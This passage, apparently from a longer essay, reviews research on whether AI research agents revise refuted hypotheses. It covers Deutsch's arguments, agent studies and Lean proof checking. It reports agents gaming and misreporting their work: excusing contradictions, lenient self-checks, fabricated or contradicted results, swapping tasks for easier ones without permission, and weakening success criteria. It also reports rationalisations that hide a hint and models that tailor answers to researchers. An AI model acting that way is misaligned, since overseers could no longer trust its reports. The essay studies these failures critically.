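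This evidence is weaker than it looks. Larger models learn more from the same documents, so they may have started with a stronger false belief, which would hide any improvement in their ability to correct it. GPT-4.1 is also far behind today's leading systems. Slocum and colleagues point out that developers may not yet have trained models to use their reasoning to question what they already believe. Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with systems that act on their beliefs. A model that ran a bakery using false beliefs about baking would have to explain why its cakes burned, which is a different kind of pressure from answering an opponent in a debate.

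A better test would implant the same falsehoods, equally firmly, in models of increasing ability. Some falsehoods should have many consequences and others few, but all should be equally plausible to the models beforehand. The inverse cube law is implausible and has many consequences, so its fragility could be due to either. The models would then do practical work in which the false beliefs caused failures, with no hint about the reason. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the more capable models should abandon the falsehoods with many consequences sooner, and correct the beliefs that depended on them.

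The researchers would also have to implant some true claims in the same way, because a model that discarded both the true and the false claims would only be distrusting its recent training. They could not rely on the models' answers, since a capable model might recognise the experiment and give the answer the researchers seemed to want. They would have to examine its work and internal activity, using measures not used in its training. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded one version of their model for treating a claim as true without mentioning the label, and they acknowledge that it may have learned to stop mentioning the label without believing the claim more firmly.

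## AI research agents that keep refuted hypotheses

AI research agents are language models that use software tools to run experiments and analyse data, and the results often contradict their predictions. Before any such agents existed, the physicist David Deutsch gave a reason to think they would handle these results badly.

### Deutsch on guesses and goals

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch starts from how people learn from each other. A child who watches an adult cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling can copy the skill only by guessing that the adult wants to make a fire. Most first guesses are wrong, so the child also needs a way to correct them. Deutsch thinks Bayesian updating is inadequate for this because it can only adjust or choose between guesses the child already has. If the child has thought only of a toy and a musical instrument, updating will never produce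 the idea of a fire. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that all new knowledge comes from inventing ideas and criticising them.

Deutsch regards goals as ideas too, which a thinker must be able to criticise and replace. Chess programs can't do this. Programmers have improved them since 1948, he says, by confining their search ever more closely to moves likely to lead to a win. An artificial general intelligence would also have to be able to play for an interesting position or invent a different game. He concludes that nobody will create one by defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it, and that a stream of external rewards and punishments would be "poison" to it. He sees a warning in prehistory, when people capable of thinking invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years because, he argues, their societies trained them to dread anything new.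 He quotes Jacob Bronowski's remark that most civilisations have asked children "simply to conform to the image of the adult".

Deutsch is right that Bayes' rule does not supply hypotheses. Solomonoff's prior avoids this problem by giving every computable hypothesis some credence from the start, but no computer can calculate the prior, so a real system still needs a way to come up with new hypotheses.

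His claim about goals is harder to defend, and the psychologist Steven Pinker challenged it in a conversation that Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch had pointed out that nobody in 1900 would have expected uranium to help meet the demand for electricity in 2000, so a machine unable to think about uranium would have got stuck. Pinker agreed that such a machine would need unrestricted knowledge, but asked why its goals couldn't stay fixed. Deutsch answered that the machine would have to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, and would need values it could change to choose well. But these are choices about means, and a paperclip maximiser could drop one line of research for another while still wanting only paperclips.

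Developers train research agents largely by setting testable objectives. If Deutsch is right, agents trained this way should do well when they have a recipe to follow, and badly when they have to recognise that an idea has failed and think of another.

### Ignored evidence and fixed beliefs

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on problems from eight scientific fields. They used three models, each connected to its tools in two different ways. Some problems were mostly routine, such as carrying out a molecular simulation by a prescribed method. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one, the agent had a limited amount of a sample and had to identify the metals dissolved in it by choosing which reagents to add.

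The best agents came close to full marks on the guided routine problems. Even the best agent scored below 60 per cent on the hardest versions of two of the hypothesis-driven problems, identifying dissolved metals and working out a molecule's structure. This roughly fits Deutsch's argument.

To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in 626 written records as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on, and mark the links between them. Three experts reviewed a sample of 25 records and agreed with 95.7 per cent of the labels. In 68 per cent of all the records, the agent gathered some evidence and never used it. In 53 per cent it made a claim that it never tested, and in 71 per cent it never revised a hypothesis. Contrary evidence led to a revision in only 26 per cent. The models differed a good deal:

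| Share of records in which the agent … | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignored some evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| left a claim untested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| left a contradiction unrepaired | 23% | 24% | 8% |

In one of the records with an unrepaired contradiction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify an organic compound from its spectra. These included a proton NMR spectrum, in which each signal comes from a set of hydrogen atoms and its size shows how many there are. The agent suspected a particular isopropyl ester and simulated its proton NMR spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogens at 1.46 ppm, but the nearby signal in the real spectrum, at 1.43 ppm, came from only three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester".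 It then calculated a chemical formula, and in its next message it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, explaining that simulations are only approximate and that the other signals fitted.

A simulation can easily misplace a signal slightly, but a more accurate one would still have shown six hydrogens, because they are part of the structure the agent proposed. Haugeland demanded that people refuse to ignore such violations, but this agent correctly identified one and then excused it.

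The percentages are weaker evidence than the example. An agent counts as ignoring evidence even if it used every result but one, and an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise. GPT-OSS may have ignored less evidence only because it gathered less. The method also misses revisions that an agent makes without announcing them. In one simulation, GPT-4o mistook a folder for the file it needed. It later used a file inside that folder, so it had evidently noticed the mistake, but Ríos-García and colleagues present the run as an example of an agent never revising its beliefs.

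Written reasoning can also make an agent look more responsive to evidence than it is. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one answer. The models often switched to that answer and wrote reasons that did not mention the hint. A probe of their internal activity before they wrote any reasoning predicted the switch about as well as another model that read all the reasoning.

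Some of the failures probably have ordinary causes. When a record grew too long for the model to read, the program around it cut earlier tool results to 100 characters, so the agent could no longer use the evidence that had been removed. This truncation doesn't explain the ester case, because the agent had described the contradiction only two messages before it answered. Ríos-García and colleagues tested no human chemists, so it is unclear how often people with the same tools and limits would do something similar. The three models are also well behind today's best.

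### Agents that notice and don't act

Changing the data tests more directly whether an answer depends on the evidence. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, a study from October, Zhang and Li (2026) did this with newer models. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about data on how active each gene is in individual cells. For each question, they prepared one version of the data with the evidence intact, one with it removed and one with it reversed to support a different answer. They confirmed every change with a statistic they had chosen in advance.

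In one question, agents must name the gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted that gene from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that it was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". When they instead swapped the values for PECAM1 with those for a muscle gene, PAX7, so that the data pointed to PAX7, various agents still answered PECAM1 in 11 of 16 runs.

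Across all 18 questions, agents based on Claude models were right 95 per cent of the time with the original data and 83 per cent of the time with no data. When the evidence was missing, they said in only 35 per cent of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in most of those runs they still gave the original answer. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 per cent. Zhang and Li also found that in 41 per cent of cases the Claude agents were right at first, reacted when the evidence was removed and followed it when it was reversed.

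Some of this behavior is sensible. If a question has no "can't tell" option, an agent that lacks evidence should give its best guess. When Zhang and Li added such an option, Claude agents gave the original answer less than half as often. PECAM1 is also a standard marker, so a biologist whose data conflicted with that would suspect the data, as would a Bayesian with a high enough credence. But a biologist would mention the conflict, and the agents didn't in most of the runs where they kept the original answer after a reversal.

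The agents could follow the evidence. Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data then fell from 87 per cent to 27 per cent, close to chance, and the agents followed reversed evidence in 93 per cent of runs instead of 58 per cent. Their prior knowledge of the genes had evidently interfered with their use of the data. This may be why Claude Sonnet 5, which got every original question right, met the combined standard in only 31 per cent of cases, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 met it in 56 per cent. These figures overstate Haiku's lead, though, because it sometimes changed its answer without saying that evidence was missing.

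These agents therefore made the opposite mistake from the models that gave up a correct sum because a calculator disagreed. Both give the wrong weight to what they already believe, and the size and direction of the mistake depend on how the evidence reaches them. Neither mistake looks like a general inability to revise beliefs.

### Whole research projects

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) gave agents more freedom. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a successful one would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15, with no time limit, and none of the 135 resulting papers met every condition. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check. Ninety papers did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that their own records contradicted, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed.

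The researchers then read the full records of 64 submissions. In 58, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch program included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but used the launch program's list of runs instead of its original plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four of the planned runs had never started.

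In 34 of the records, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and stopped trying to meet it. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method did worse than the old one when fitted to the full data, and again on three other materials. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent wrote a paper that reported these shortcomings. It correctly revised its belief about the method but did not go back and try another approach. These 34 records are therefore mainly inquiries that ended too soon. In 21 records, the agent replaced the task with an easier one without permission.

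*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes clearer cases of agents protecting a failed idea. AGON is a research system in which some agents produce work and others criticise it. In one project, a programming mistake made a search procedure pursue its worst option at every step. When someone asked why the results were poor, the system gave a plausible account of how the procedure balances exploration against success, without checking the values that would have exposed the mistake. When a method kept failing, the system sometimes weakened its definition of success, which in one case raised the success rate from zero to 100 per cent.

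The same system also gave up good ideas too easily. A reviewing agent that had read only the abstract of an earlier paper wrongly claimed that the paper conflicted with a new proposal, and the agent responsible for the proposal changed it without checking. Sun and colleagues attribute some other failures, such as refusing to explore, to a lack of "motivation". They give examples but no rates, and the label describes the agents' behavior rather than establishing what the models want.

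So far, many of these failures are becoming rarer as models improve, whereas they should persist if a lack of caring caused them. In Lee and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 passed the integrity check on none of its 15 projects, its successor Opus 5.5 passed on 4, and GPT-6 Astra passed on 11. GPT-6 Astra's figure may be too high because the researchers had it grade its own papers. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two Claude models. Opus 5 satisfied 60 per cent of the individual integrity requirements, and Opus 5.5 satisfied 90 per cent.

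### When agents must record their credences

If an agent can notice a conflict and then pass over it, one remedy is to make it write down what it believes and what each result does to that belief. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a protocol of this kind for an agent based on GPT-5.5. Its task was to find out which crystal structures a particular simulation model favours for a family of compounds, and to explain why. The protocol has four main rules:

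1. The agent enters each hypothesis in a register, with a starting credence and a reason for it.
2. It may change a credence only by attaching a piece of evidence. For computed results, it must also certify that the method and the result are sound.
3. It may mark a hypothesis as supported only when its credence is at least 0.8, and as refuted only when it is 0.2 or lower.
4. Nobody can delete an entry, so anyone can trace how each credence changed.

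An agent with the same model and tools but an ordinary plan-and-replan routine spent 83 per cent of its steps on tests and never explicitly updated a credence. With the protocol, the agent updated a credence after 78 per cent of its evidence steps. In one run it gave a credence of 0.50 to a textbook explanation based on how certain electrons distort a crystal. Tests lowered this to 0.14. The agent proposed a refined version at 0.58, and further tests lowered that to 0.18. It then looked for a different electronic effect and found one that became part of its final rule.

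The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the ordinary agent had nowhere to record a credence, so a rate of zero is not surprising. There were also only three runs of each kind, and Takahara and Mizoguchi compared how the agents worked without testing whether the protocol led to better conclusions. The protocol can stop an agent from forgetting a bad result, but the agent chose its own numbers and judged its own evidence, so it could still assign 0.85 to a hypothesis that deserves 0.2. No hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended below 0.5, which could mean that the agent's confidence was justified or that it never tested its favoured hypotheses severely.

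Still, a set of rules got the same model to abandon hypotheses in light of evidence, without changing its goals. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) suggest another cause unrelated to motives. Scientific journals mostly publish successful results and leave out failed attempts and abandoned hypotheses, so a model trained on them gets few examples of scientists giving up an idea. As evidence that records of failure can be very useful, they cite an experiment in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did.

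### How a proof checker rejects errors

In mathematics a computer can do much of the critic's work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

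A much easier theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even, shows how this works. To prove it, a system starts with a = 2m and b = 2n and has to supply a whole number k such that a + b = 2k. If it proposes k = m + n, it still has to show that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). This follows from a rule of arithmetic that Lean has already verified, so Lean accepts the proof. If it proposes k = mn, it has to show that 2m + 2n = 2mn. This is false when m and n are both 1, since the left side is 4 and the right side is 2. No sequence of permitted steps can prove the equation, so Lean rejects every attempt.

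Lean applies the same rules whether the system that wrote the proof is pursuing truth, reward or something else. The agent with the isopropyl ester could excuse a contradiction by pointing out that simulations are approximate, but no such argument would make Lean accept an invalid proof. Bisht and colleagues note that a proof checker either verifies a result or returns a detailed list of errors within seconds.

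A system could still cheat by proving a statement that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis, slipping in an extra assumption, or exploiting a fault in the checker. People therefore have to read the theorem statement and the list of assumptions, which Lean can print, and run the proof through more than one checker. This is far less work than checking every step by hand.

A checker can show that a step fails, but not which approach to try instead, so someone or something still has to invent the steps. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

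### Where no such checker exists

In mathematics, outside correction can achieve much of what Haugeland thought required caring. The people who built Lean and insist on using it care whether proofs are correct, but the system that searches for a proof doesn't need to. Human science also works partly this way. In Walker's dialogue, Deutsch credits modern progress to what Popper called traditions of criticism. A scientist who is too fond of a theory does limited harm if rivals are eager to refute it.

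Outside mathematics, corrections are slower and less certain. Bisht and colleagues give the example of searching for new battery materials. Calculating whether a material is stable takes hours and gives only an approximate answer. Trying to make the material can take months, and someone must then interpret the result before it counts as evidence.

Engineers could automate some of these checks. A program that compared the number of hydrogens in each signal would have caught the mistake about the ester. But real samples contain impurities and their signals can overlap, so a strict program would sometimes reject the right compound. Someone would then have to decide when to overrule it.

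Sometimes the rule that a checker applies is wrong. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals said was impossible. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for years, but atoms can in fact form an ordered pattern that never exactly repeats, and Shechtman later won a Nobel Prize. An automatic checker based on the crystallography of 1982 would have rejected his result. Unlike a surprising theorem in Lean, a surprising measurement can be a reason to change the rules used to check it.

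A second AI system could act as the critic, but it may share the first one's faults. Zhang and Li had language models grade the agents' work and gave them the original answer key. When the evidence had changed, the graders nearly always scored an agent that ignored the change above one that followed it. When told to judge whether the answer followed from the data, they scored the agent that followed the evidence higher in about three-quarters of comparisons, or slightly more.

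### How much of Deutsch's argument survives

On the strongest reading of Deutsch's argument, a program trained to meet testable objectives cannot produce new ideas. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against this reading, because developers train models like Claude largely in this way, and Claude helped to find a proof that no mathematician had found.

Deutsch could reply that proving a given theorem is like winning at chess, because people set the goal in advance. People did choose the problems, but he also held that programs with fixed goals succeed by searching only promising branches, and nobody could have told Claude which branches would lead to this proof.

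Deutsch's own account of human origins raises a further difficulty. Natural selection applied one fixed standard, reproduction, and produced people who can question any goal they have. Deutsch considers creating an artificial general intelligence by a similar process in a simulated world. He objects that this would cause immense suffering, but doesn't say it would have to fail. If it could succeed, training a system against a fixed standard need not give it fixed goals.

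He is still right that open-ended research has no complete test of success. Even in mathematics, Lean can verify a proof that nobody understands, and it cannot show that a question was badly posed or that another one matters more.

Researchers have to make such decisions, so they need to be able to revise their objectives. Some of the agents already do this, but badly. AGON weakened its definition of success when a method failed, and agents in Lee and colleagues' study swapped their tasks for easier ones. Deutsch wants objectives to be open to criticism, but these agents changed theirs in ways that shielded their work from it. An agent that is free to rewrite its objectives also needs a reason to prefer ones that would expose its mistakes, and an interest in truth would give it that reason. Without that interest, a critic has to compare the new objective with the old one and be able to reject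 the change.
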